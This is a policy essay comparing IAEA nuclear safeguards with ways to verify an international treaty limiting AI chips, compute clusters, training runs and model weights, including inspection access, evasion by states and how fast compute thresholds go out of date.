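These limits apply to the whole state, so a government cannot exempt all its plutonium by dividing it among a hundred laboratories. Exempt material returns to safeguards if its owner processes or stores it together with safeguarded material. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must still report the quantities, uses and locations of most exempt material.

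An owner cannot exempt its own material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear operators in the United States, sets out the American rule in *IAEA Nuclear Material Exemptions and Terminations*. The US government may ask the IAEA to exempt material, and the NRC then notifies the company concerned.

### Small sets of chips and safe applications

The draft treaty lets owners keep sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, as long as nobody combines them into larger clusters, rotates them between sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for banned training. Article V does not cap the national total. A country could have a thousand such sets, or 16,000 H100-equivalents, without telling the technical body how many there were. If it secretly brought them together, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in under 18 hours.

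Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have registered their clusters. If they are right, a national ceiling would be a small burden. But the size of the ceiling depends on the training limit. If a country could exempt no more than one significant quantity, as with natural uranium, and inspectors worked to a monthly goal, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would allow it 390 exempt H100-equivalents. Twenty-five sets of 16 H100s would exceed that, and the universities of one medium-sized country might own more. A ban at 10^26 FLOP would allow 39,000, which is much more realistic.

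A drafter who wants the lower ban could leave the small sets exempt from inspection but require each state to report their total number and general location. Exempt chips would return to the full accounts when someone moved them into a building with registered chips, as exempt uranium does.

The nuclear rules for safe applications depend on whether anyone can recover the material. If a manufacturer puts uranium into an alloy or a ceramic, the state can request an exemption while the uranium is recoverable. Safeguards can end only if the state and the IAEA agree that recovery is no longer practicable. By the same reasoning, a processor in a medical scanner could be exempt but remain on a register, because a technician could remove it. A data-centre chip used for weather forecasting should get no exemption, because its owner could assign it to a training run the same day.

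The draft applies its exceptions to activities, so the chips stay under control. For example, the technical body may oversee medical technology training runs above the ban threshold instead of forbidding them, or presume approval for smaller ones. This works if inspectors can confirm that the run produces the declared system. "Medical technology" is broad enough that a general model that answers doctors' questions might qualify, unless the exception also limited what else the model could do.

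Plutonium rich in plutonium-238 is exempt because of the properties of the material itself. The closest AI equivalent would be the proposed inference-only chip, if independent tests had shown that nobody could restore the missing functions.

### When control ends

Under paragraph 11 of the IAEA text, safeguards end when the Agency determines that nuclear material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become practicably irrecoverable. In the American version, the NRC's *§ 75.28 Termination from IAEA safeguards* (2018), the government asks for termination, the IAEA decides and the commission informs the holder, as under the exemption rule. EU Monitor notes that European directives give member states direct influence over what counts as radioactive waste, but nuclear material in that waste stays under IAEA safeguards until it meets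 the Agency's technical criteria.

The draft treaty is equally strict about chips. It treats a broken, defective, surplus or decommissioned chip as a working one until the technical body has coordinated the certification of its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and they need explicit permission to salvage or resell the components.

Without this rule, an operator could report working chips as broken and sell them. Suppose it reported 5 per cent of the 50,000 chips in the example as broken each year. If those 2,500 chips still worked, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than five days.

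The rule could be a nuisance for honest owners. The draft also requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within a country, and the technical body has to approve the transfer. An operator that sends about 50 faulty chips a week back to the manufacturer would be filing notices constantly. Factories have a bigger problem, because they discard many processors that never worked, and the draft doesn't make clear whether these count as defective chips. A drafter could let owners file one notice for regular repair shipments and let inspectors certify scrap in batches.

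Nuclear safeguards also have a category, "retained waste", for material that is out of use but still recoverable. A state can move material in residues to this category if it doesn't consider recovery practicable or desirable for now. The material then leaves the plant's inventory but stays under safeguards. Dead chips could go into a similar account until someone destroyed them, so that data centres would not have to list them as working equipment.

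Retired models are harder to deal with. Inspectors can watch a developer erase a file, but they cannot establish that the model is practicably irrecoverable, because another copy may exist. Dilution is a closer comparison, because a retired model adds little danger once anyone can download a more capable one. At that point the agreement could end most of the developer's duties, but the register should still keep the model's fingerprint in case an unmodified copy turns up.

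## What inspectors could examine under each choice

An agreement that defines its object and starting point also settles much of what inspectors may look at. They need access to whatever lets them check the object and have little claim to anything else. A uranium plant can let inspectors into the room where it weighs cylinders and keep them out of the design office, but inspectors checking a training run have to look at code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

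### What nuclear inspectors routinely see

The IAEA model agreement gives inspectors wide access at first and later restricts most of it. While they check a state's initial report, inspectors may go anywhere that the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. The state and the Agency then agree on "strategic points" in each plant, such as the weighing room. Together, these points must let inspectors collect all the information they need under normal conditions. From then on, paragraph 76(c) limits routine inspections to those points and the accounting records.

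At these points inspectors may take their own measurements, check the operator's instruments, watch staff take samples and obtain duplicates. They may attach seals and install equipment if the state has agreed. Paragraph 87 forbids them to operate the plant or direct its staff. The state may send officials along and object to particular inspectors, though the Board can take up repeated objections. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the state can show the drawings on its own premises instead of sending them to the Agency. The Agency may not pass what it learns to other states, except for specific information that its Board needs.

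The model agreement also limits how much the Agency can inspect. For each reactor, it allows one sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days of up to eight hours. Keeping one inspector in a data centre around the clock would take 1,095 such days a year, about 22 times as many. Inspectors normally announce a routine visit a week ahead, or 24 hours ahead at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. They may make some routine visits without notice.

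### Special inspections and North Korea's refusal

Paragraph 73 lets the Agency make a special inspection if the information from the state and from routine inspections is not adequate for its task. A special inspection can cover places and information beyond the strategic points. Under paragraph 77, the Agency and the state must consult at once, and the Agency may obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can take the question to the Board, and either side can ask for arbitration. Under paragraph 18, if the Board decides that some action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending.

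The Agency has rarely asked for a special inspection, and the best-known one it requested never took place. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. The Agency's analysis of samples suggested several campaigns, and American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like waste stores. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked to inspect both. North Korea refused, and the Board called access essential and urgent. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

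North Korea argued that the agreement did not cover the sites because they were military and had nothing to do with nuclear material. It also objected that the Agency was acting on intelligence from an enemy. A state in its position could also argue that the words "in agreement with the State" give it a veto. The Agency reads paragraph 73 as applying when a state's declarations are inconsistent. On that reading, the state cannot limit a special inspection to places it has declared. Paragraphs 18, 21 and 22 would also serve little purpose if a state's refusal were final.

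The Agency had the better legal argument, because the model agreement does not exempt military sites as such or limit where the Agency's suspicions may come from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reasonably cites the case in its commentary as a precedent for using intelligence supplied by states, since the photographs showed inspectors where to look. The Agency's legal right did not get inspectors access, but it did lead to a formal finding against North Korea, which allowed the Agency to take the case to the Security Council.

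### Complementary access and managed access

The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit more places without accusing anyone, under what it calls complementary access. Under Article 5 of the model text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' NPT briefing book (2026), inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site, not only the strategic points, as well as mines, closed-down plants and other locations that the state has declared. The IAEA may also name any other location in the country and ask to take environmental samples there, such as soil or surface swabs.

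Under Article 4, the Agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything the state has declared. It chooses places selectively, or goes where it has a question to resolve. It must give at least 24 hours' written notice with its reasons, or two hours for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. If it finds an inconsistency, it must give the state a chance to explain before drawing any conclusion.

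Article 7 covers managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits. A state may ask for it to stop the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. Its staff might cover a machine with a sheet, switch off screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of touring them all. But the arrangements must still let the Agency give "credible assurance" that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities, so the state may not cover what the inspectors came to check.

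Owners of centrifuge plants had worked out a similar arrangement by 1983. They let inspectors into the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year. Inspectors look for extra pipes and connections that would let the plant make highly enriched uranium, but they see only the outside of the centrifuges, so the rotor design stays secret.

### Weapons work without nuclear material

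The dispute over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, concerned work that may have involved no nuclear material. Inspectors visited parts of it in 2005 and found nothing. In 2011 the Agency reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there for explosives tests relevant to a nuclear weapon. It asked to see the building, and Iran refused for more than three years. Satellite images from that period showed demolition and earth-moving around the building. In September 2015 Iranian staff took samples while the Agency monitored them, and the Director General then walked through an empty building. The Agency concluded that Iran's earlier work on the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

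Iran relied on the purpose clause. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, in force since 1974, follows the model agreement, including its "exclusive purpose" of checking for diversion. Iran argued that a building without nuclear material holds nothing to divert, and so nothing for the Agency to verify. On this view, testing conventional explosives might breach the NPT, but policing the whole treaty is not the Agency's job.

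The Agency's case rests on the word "all", which includes hidden material. The Agency cannot know that a building contains no nuclear material without looking inside. Weapon designers often use natural or depleted uranium in such tests as a stand-in for the bomb material, and evidence that a state has worked on a warhead is a reason to doubt that it has declared all its uranium. Security Council resolutions had separately ordered Iran to cooperate, so the Agency did not depend on the safeguards agreement alone. It never formally asked for a special inspection of Parchin.

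Each side is partly right, because the agreement supports a visit to look for nuclear material wherever the evidence points, but gives much weaker support to an investigation of weapon design for its own sake. The Additional Protocol would not have settled the matter. It requires states to declare research that doesn't involve nuclear material, but only on listed parts of the fuel cycle, such as enrichment and reprocessing, and warhead design is not on the list. At a place like Parchin, the protocol would have given inspectors a right to take environmental samples, and they could have used other methods only if the samples left the question open. Iran was also not applying the protocol at the time. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016, under the nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021.

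An AI agreement could have the same gap. A team could write the software for a banned training run in an office with no AI chips, months before the run begins and before any weights exist. Under any of the four mandates, the team's employer could argue as Iran did. Drafters should therefore state whether inspectors may follow evidence of a violation to a place where the safeguarded object is absent, and what they may do there.

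### Permitted military uses

Neither North Korea nor Iran invoked paragraph 14, the model agreement's one military exception, which covers uses such as submarine fuel. Under it, the state must tell the Agency what the activity is and confirm that the material will not go into explosives while it is outside safeguards. The two sides then agree on timing and reporting. The state keeps the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, but the Agency does not approve the military activity or learn any classified details of it. Full safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use.

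The United States protected itself more broadly in its own Additional Protocol, which *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) analyses article by article. The protocol allows the United States to exclude the IAEA wherever inspectors would gain access to activities of direct national security significance, or to places and information associated with them. The United States would probably ask for a similar clause in an AI agreement, and China would then want one too.

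### One data centre under four mandates

A hypothetical cloud company owns a data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents. In one hall, 38,000 chips process customers' questions. In another, a developer uses 4,000 chips to fine-tune an existing model, and has declared the job at 5 × 10^22 FLOP. A defence ministry rents a locked hall with the other 8,000 chips for classified work.

**Advanced chips.** Inspectors may demand the serial number, type and position of every chip, and records of purchases, repairs and disposals. They may ask to see chips chosen at random by serial number. They have no reason to read usage logs or ask who the customers are. In the ministry's hall, staff could cover the cabling, switch off the screens and let inspectors read the labels on a sample of servers. If that still reveals too much, inspectors could record chips as they enter and leave, and the ministry would report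 how many it has, much as paragraph 14 requires for submarine fuel.

If the cloud company then connected the customers' hall to the ministry's with fast cables, it would create a single cluster of 46,000 chips. Inspectors with this mandate would have nothing to report, because every chip would keep its serial number and stay in its rack.

**Compute clusters.** Inspectors would find those cables because they would check the wiring. Article V of the draft treaty requires a register of each cluster's chips, updated at least every 90 days, that lists their location, type, quantity, identifiers and "associated interconnects". Inspectors could also ask for the network plan, the power supply's capacity and the design of any planned extension. The ministry's 8,000 chips form one cluster simply because they are in one place, so inspectors don't need to see how the ministry has wired them and only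 need to trace the cables that leave the hall.

A mandate that covers only clusters doesn't let inspectors check what the clusters are computing. Suppose the developer's job actually uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the declared amount and three times the draft's limit for post-training. On the draft's assumptions about speed, the job would take 21 hours instead of three and a half, and the register would still be accurate. Because the draft also limits training, Article VII requires states to accept continuous checks on total chip usage at every declared cluster, by inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, or reruns of declared jobs.

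Inspectors may ask for the most when an agreement attaches to training runs. They need usage logs for the whole site to work out how many chip-hours remain unexplained. Article IV of the draft also lets them see all the code and data for the fine-tuning job, obtain its checkpoints, including the finished model, and withhold approval. The technical body agrees in advance on small changes that the developer may make during the job. Nuclear inspectors may not even direct a plant's staff, and they have no comparable power to stop work from starting.

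The draft also protects the developer by requiring that the technical body's staff see the data under supervision, that a log record their access, and that inspectors take no data or storage devices out of the building. Inspectors should not see customers' questions and answers, because they only have to establish that the customers' hall is not training anything, and measurements of power and network traffic may be enough for that. With this mandate, they could catch the oversized job, but they would have no reason to watch the file it produced, so they would miss an employee who copied the weights onto a drive and walked out.

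If the agreement attached to model weights, inspectors would be allowed to ask which registered models the site holds, where each copy is, who has opened the files and how much data leaves the building. They could compute a file's fingerprint themselves, and test the model if the agreement provides for testing. They would not be entitled to examine the training data, the code or the chips' serial numbers. They could check the model that serves customers and the one produced by the fine-tuning job. If someone in the building trained a new model and never registered it, inspectors would have no entry to compare it with.

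| Mandate | Inspectors may demand | They must leave alone | In the classified hall | Violation they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Serial numbers, positions, records of transfer and disposal | Network layout, usage logs, code, data, weights | Count of chips, by sample or at the door | Halls secretly joined into one cluster |
| Compute clusters | The same identifiers for chips on site, network layout, power capacity | Usage logs, code, data, weights | Cables and power lines that enter or leave | A training job six times its declared size |
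| Training runs | Usage logs, and for declared runs the code, data and checkpoints | Customers' questions and answers, unrelated business records | Some proof that no large run took place | A stolen copy of the weights |
| Model weights | Fingerprints, locations of copies, access logs, outgoing data, tests | Training code and data, chip inventories | A fingerprint at most | A new model that nobody registered |

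### The classified tenant

The ministry's hall is an inconvenience for inspectors under a chip or cluster mandate, but a serious gap under a training mandate. At the speeds the draft assumes, the hall's 8,000 H100s would reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. If inspectors cannot look into the hall at all, the ministry could break the ban every other day.

Paragraph 14 is of little help here. It suits submarine fuel because the Agency knows how much uranium went in and can measure what comes back. Inspectors who counted the chips in the classified hall would still not know what the chips had computed. A drafter can therefore borrow the paragraph for an agreement on chips, but an agreement that limits training needs at least a limited check on how the hall is used.

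Article VII(5) of the draft keeps sensitive sites under the agreement, but with more automatic monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around their visits. Scher and colleagues intend this for intelligence agencies and armed forces whose computers may have nothing to do with AI. They acknowledge that lighter treatment for some sites could weaken the agreement if other members thought it unfair. A simpler remedy would be to forbid classified tenants from sharing a building with commercial AI work, which would at least stop a state from shielding a large commercial site by renting part of it to its army.

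### The European power to evaluate models

The EU AI Act already gives a public authority access to a developer's code and weights. Under Article 91, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*.

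If the documents are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows its AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Office may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for failing to comply, which can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A special inspection under paragraph 73 similarly becomes available once ordinary information has proved inadequate.

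The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the detailed rules. Access may include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, but the access it requests must suit the aims of the evaluation. It can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of the company and have adequate information security, and the company can object to an expert who doesn't meet these requirements.

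The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that could record what evaluators do with the model, because a company that can see the test questions might train the model to pass them. The draft treaty instead requires logs of inspectors' access to training data, because without a log a company could not prove that an inspector had copied its data. A treaty between rivals would have to deal with both dangers. One solution is to keep the log but seal it, so that neither side can read it unless someone alleges a theft.

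In the invented data centre, these powers would cover the model in the customers' hall, and probably the fine-tuned one, if their developer offers them on the European market. They would not give anyone a count of the chips, and they would not cover the ministry's hall, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Europe's rules therefore come closest to a mandate over weights. But they give a regulator power over companies, and no treaty body could fine the United States or China the way the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

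### Who orders an inspection and who sees the results

The draft treaty's counterpart to special inspections is the challenge inspection, which any member may request for a suspected secret site. If the Executive Council agrees, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. Each state can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

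Giving 24 hours' notice is riskier here than in nuclear inspections. Uranium particles can stay on surfaces for years, which is why Iran's clean-up at Parchin aroused suspicion. Before inspectors arrive, an operator can erase a terabyte of weights or send it elsewhere over a fast connection, and a search of departing vehicles would not reveal the transfer. Challenge inspections would work well for finding hidden chips, which are hard to move unnoticed. But inspectors looking for hidden computation would need records that the operator could not alter, and an undeclared site might have none.

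A bigger weakness is the voting rule. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block any challenge inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A drafter who wants inspections to reach the two leading AI powers should also copy the convention's voting rule, although neither country is likely to accept it easily.

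The draft also departs from nuclear practice on confidentiality. The IAEA may not share what it learns with other states, but the draft's technical body must give Washington and Beijing everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. This suits two governments that trust their own analysts more than any international staff. But it also means that both governments would see anything that anyone else shows an inspector. A British or Japanese developer might accept a foreign inspector in its data centre but not those terms.

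### Access that reassures also exposes

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that this conflict between reassurance and secrecy is the central problem of verifying limits on AI. He builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain why arms control is so rare. An agreement must give states enough transparency to judge whether a rival is complying, but they won't sign it if the same access would reveal too many of their own weaknesses, which the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war.

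His historical example is the negotiation in early 1963 over a full ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

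Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size in advance. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. He thinks the familiar difficulties would then make one another worse. More assurance would expose more secrets, while limiting that exposure would leave uncertainty that domestic opponents could use to demand still more assurance. Improvements in AI data analysis would make cheating easier to detect, but would also help a rival infer things the data was never meant to reveal.

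The classified hall illustrates his point. Its 8,000 chips provide 192,000 chip-hours a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 280,000. If the ministry gave inspectors only the hall's daily electricity total, it would reveal little. If legitimate work normally takes up 90 per cent of the hall, the ministry could use the spare tenth to complete a banned run in about 15 days, and the hall would look only slightly busier than usual. Readings every second might show the regular rhythm of a training run, but they would also show when the ministry was busiest and perhaps what kind of model it was using. The ministry could not take the readings back, so a rival could analyse them again years later with better software.

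However, Daley's argument is much stronger for some of the four mandates than for others. His example is an agreement on training runs, where the conflict is sharpest. A list of serial numbers would mostly show a rival how many chips a site has, which the rival may already be able to estimate from the site's power supply. A network plan would reveal more, but nothing about a model's design. Code, data and weights would let a rival build or use the model.

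This also determines how far managed access can help. The centrifuge owners could hide their rotors because inspectors were looking for suspicious pipes. Similarly, a ministry can cover its servers and still let inspectors count them, or let them trace the cables in the corridor without entering the hall. With a training run, the evidence inspectors need is often the secret itself. To check whether a developer has used a forbidden technique, an inspector has to read the code, so the developer can't hide the code and still allow the check.

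### Checks that do not reveal the data

Cryptography might let inspectors check a developer's claims without seeing the data behind them. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, decades of research have produced ways to compute on private data without revealing it. One party runs an agreed program on its own data and shows the other only the result, along with proof that it ran the right program on the right data. The article argues that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty this way. A developer might, for example, prove that its compute log adds up to 5 × 10^22 FLOP without showing the log.

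A cryptographic proof can show that the developer added up its log correctly, but it cannot by itself show that the log includes every job. If the ministry keeps a second job out of its records, every proof based on them will still succeed. Inspectors therefore need to be sure that the records come from meters and chips that nobody has tampered with, which requires physical inspection. Proving every step of a large training run would also take far more computation than the run itself, so for now such proofs are better suited to small questions, such as whether a total stays below a limit.

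*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is more explicit about what has to surround the mathematics. It sorts equipment into parts that someone watches continuously, parts that inspectors examine in random samples, and parts that the other side never trusts, even after an inspection. It also warns that a state could build a copy of the verification equipment, practise attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that worked reliably. These are the author's own assumptions, drawn from research and conversations with security experts, and the essay invites corrections.

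Its most useful proposal for a drafter is that the two sides agree beforehand on how disclosure increases when a check fails, with the last step being a decision on whether the cause was a technical error or malice. In the invented data centre, a mismatch between the meters and the log might first lead to a request for an explanation, as the Additional Protocol requires. If that did not settle it, the developer could supply a proof about the disputed job, then rerun part of it on a computer that both sides trust, and only then let inspectors read the relevant code on site. Most discrepancies would probably be resolved at an early step, so the developer would rarely have to reveal much.

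This does not remove Daley's dilemma, because a state could trigger false alarms on purpose to see more of a rival's work. A yearly cap on escalations, like the draft's cap on challenge inspections, would limit that. No procedure can create a common interest in restraint, however. Daley points out that a country that expects a decisive lead has little reason to warn its rival.

The agreement also has to provide for a state that refuses the last step. Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA text, the Board may report a state to the Security Council without proving diversion, if it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion took place. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. Under an equivalent clause for AI, a ministry could keep its hall closed, but the treaty body could then formally declare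 itself unable to verify the state's compliance.

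## Changing the definition when the technology moves

The IAEA's definition of nuclear material dates from 1956, and nuclear technology has changed a good deal since then. When the technology changes, the Agency can add a material to the definition, monitor the material without adding it, or reinterpret the existing wording. An AI treaty body would have the same options but need them far more often.

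### Neptunium and americium

The Board of Governors can add materials to the definition in Article XX of the Statute. That definition leaves out neptunium-237 and americium, which form in reactor fuel, because in 1956 it seemed unlikely that anyone would separate meaningful quantities. In the late 1990s the Board had to decide what to do about them. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) explains that several countries were studying how to remove them from nuclear waste, and that both could be used in a nuclear explosive.

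In 1999 the Board kept the definition unchanged and endorsed a monitoring scheme. According to the IAEA glossary of 2022, the Board considered the risk from neptunium much lower than from uranium or plutonium, and saw practically none from americium at the time. The Agency asked 39 states what they held, exported and separated, and whether they would send yearly updates, all voluntarily. The scheme was meant to warn the Board in time if any state without nuclear weapons came to hold a dangerous amount.

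Voluntary monitoring works only if somebody reconsiders the decision when the figures change. Rockwood and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2003 the world had more than 140 tonnes of the two elements, enough for over 5,000 weapons, and that the stock was growing by about 7 tonnes a year. The figure caused no emergency because little of the material had been separated from spent fuel or waste, but in 2019 they still thought the IAEA should reconsider the question.

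An AI agreement could keep a similar watch list for hardware outside its definition, such as gaming cards or a new kind of processor that the performance formula underrates. States would report how many they had, and if the total passed an agreed level, the parties would have to vote on adding the item to the definition. Annual reports suit neptunium and americium, whose combined stock was growing by about 5 per cent a year. A successful chip can go from first samples to hundreds of thousands of units within a year, so states would have to report at least quarterly.

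### Policy Papers 18 and 21

The IAEA has made its more important changes by reinterpreting existing text. For decades it read paragraph 34(c) as setting the starting point at the end of a conversion plant, where uranium hexafluoride comes out. But the uranium meets the paragraph's purity test earlier, once the plant has dissolved the yellowcake in acid and extracted purified uranyl nitrate. In 2003 the Secretariat, the Agency's permanent staff, moved the starting point to that stage in an internal document, Policy Paper 18.

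The Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes the effect in Canada. IAEA safeguards had never covered Cameco's yellowcake refinery at Blind River, Ontario. Under the new reading, controls began when workers fed drums of yellowcake into the production line. Tens of thousands of drums stored at the site stayed outside the full controls because their contents had not yet reached the required purity.

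Policy Paper 21, dated December 2013, went further upstream. *Implications of IAEA Policy Paper 21 for the Nuclear Industry* (Mei, Lockwood and LaMontagne, 2015) summarises it as clarifying that some ore concentrates and uranium solutions already meet the purity test before a conversion plant has finished processing them, and should therefore be subject to full accounting and regular access. Mills had improved their processes, and some were advertising concentrate pure enough to make into fuel. *Safeguards on uranium ore concentrate?*, a conference paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, asks whether rising purity means that some safeguards should move back to mines and mills.

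In March 2015 the Stimson Center predicted that a number of member states would contest Policy Paper 21. Suppliers such as Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan stood to take on new reporting duties, and the IAEA held that it could introduce policy papers by itself because they were internal. A state with uranium mills could reply that it had agreed to paragraph 33, which excludes ore processing, and had never voted on a document that applied safeguards to some mills. It could add that even the Board can't extend the definition of nuclear material for an existing agreement without the state's consent, so the staff should not be able to do something similar through an internal paper.

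The Agency has a good answer on the definition, because yellowcake was always nuclear material and the paper only applied an old purity test to a purer product. Its answer on paragraph 33 is weaker, since a mill that makes very pure concentrate is still processing ore. States have objected to other changes from the Secretariat. Rockwood and colleagues report that when the Secretariat tried in the 2010s to develop its method of planning inspections around each state as a whole, some members reacted so badly that they also challenged measures in use since the early 1990s.

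The wider reading also gave inspectors work they were not equipped to do. *An Overview of Process Monitoring* (McGinnis, 2013), written before Policy Paper 21, found that the IAEA lacked the staff and technology to verify all of a state's uranium that had not reached the starting point. Uranium content varies so much within an ore body that a mill cannot easily measure how much uranium comes in, so it cannot draw up an accurate material balance. Finished drums are much easier to track. Six of the seven largest producers were consulted, and McGinnis concluded that the industry could detect the loss of a single drum, which holds about a twentieth of a significant quantity.

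Current practice is a compromise. The IAEA's 2017 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* says that full procedures begin no later than the point where uranium first meets the purity test, often as purified uranyl nitrate. If starting the accounts in the middle of a plant would be impractical, they start earlier, for example where concentrate enters. Concentrate itself is often not covered. The IAEA determines the starting point and discusses it with the national authority.

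The Secretariat could reinterpret 34(c) because the paragraph describes what the uranium must be suitable for and doesn't name a chemical. Most AI definitions rely on numbers, and officials can't reinterpret a threshold of 10^24 FLOP as 10^23. A treaty could instead cover chips "suitable for training frontier models", which would leave room for interpretation, but owners would not know whether their chips were covered, and each government would suspect the interpreters of favouring the other side. It would be safer to change the numbers only by amendment and let the technical body interpret terms such as "post-training", if it publishes each interpretation and gives members time to object.

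### How fast a compute limit ages

A limit on computation becomes less strict every year, even if nobody touches it. Developers find better algorithms and better data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. If the parties want the limit to keep blocking the same level of capability, they have to lower it at the same rate:

limit after t years = original limit ÷ (annual improvement)^t

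The table applies two rates of decline in the computation needed for a given capability to two limits in the draft treaty on superintelligence, 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters and 10^24 FLOP for training runs. The first rate is an assumed threefold fall a year. The second is about sixfold a year, which Epoch AI estimated in December 2025.

| Years | Cluster limit, threefold | Cluster limit, sixfold | Training ban, threefold | Training ban, sixfold |
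|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years at the slower rate, a gaming computer with two RTX 4090 cards would exceed the cluster limit. At the faster rate, a single card would be more than four times the limit, and the ban on training would start below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft now starts to require approval. At some point the parties would have to choose between inspecting homes and letting the permitted capability rise.

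Nobody knows the rate well enough to plan around it. Epoch AI's estimate is highly uncertain, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the draft was written, have estimated a higher rate. As a hypothetical example, a sixteenfold rate would bring the limit down to a single H100 within a year. A rate estimated for large models also may not apply to the much smaller runs that someone could hide on two servers.

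A compute threshold starts to go out of date before anyone signs the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that models trained at its threshold will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. If training efficiency triples each year, a treaty that adopted the 10^24 FLOP threshold unchanged a year after the draft appeared would allow what 3 × 10^24 FLOP could have achieved at publication.

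A limit meant to cover only the leading developers becomes too low over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. The paper cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. To keep covering only the leaders, the threshold should grow fourfold a year and reach 1.6 × 10^26 after two years, whereas to hold capability constant it should fall to 1.1 × 10^24 over the same period. These figures differ by a factor of 144, so an amendment clause has to state which aim the limit serves. Otherwise, whoever controls the limit could move it either way and claim to be keeping up with technology.

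### Who can change the number, and how quickly

The next table compares several procedures. Its last two columns start from a limit that was right when the procedure began and show how many times too high it would be when the change took effect.

| Procedure | Who must agree | Delay | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in the draft treaty | Treaty bodies, subject to veto | 30 days | 1.1 | 1.2 |
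| Delegated act under the EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 months, or 6 if extended | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Change to the Additional Protocol's annexes | IAEA Board | 4 months after adoption | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Annual review | All parties | Up to a year, plus negotiation | 3 or more | 6 or more |
| Indexed formula | All parties, once | None | 1 if the rate is right | 1 if the rate is right |

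Scher and colleagues keep the number of parties needed to modify their agreement small so that it can respond quickly. The United States and China would have the decisive say. Thirty days is fast enough at any plausible rate of progress, but the veto lets either country block a lower limit to protect its own project. The two could also act together against other countries, for example by declaring an emergency and setting the limit just below the size of a run planned in France or India. A drafter could reduce this danger by requiring published technical reasons and letting the change lapse unless a wider group of members confirmed it. Emergency powers should also only tighten limits, because loosening a limit for a month may allow someone to train a model that nobody can recall.

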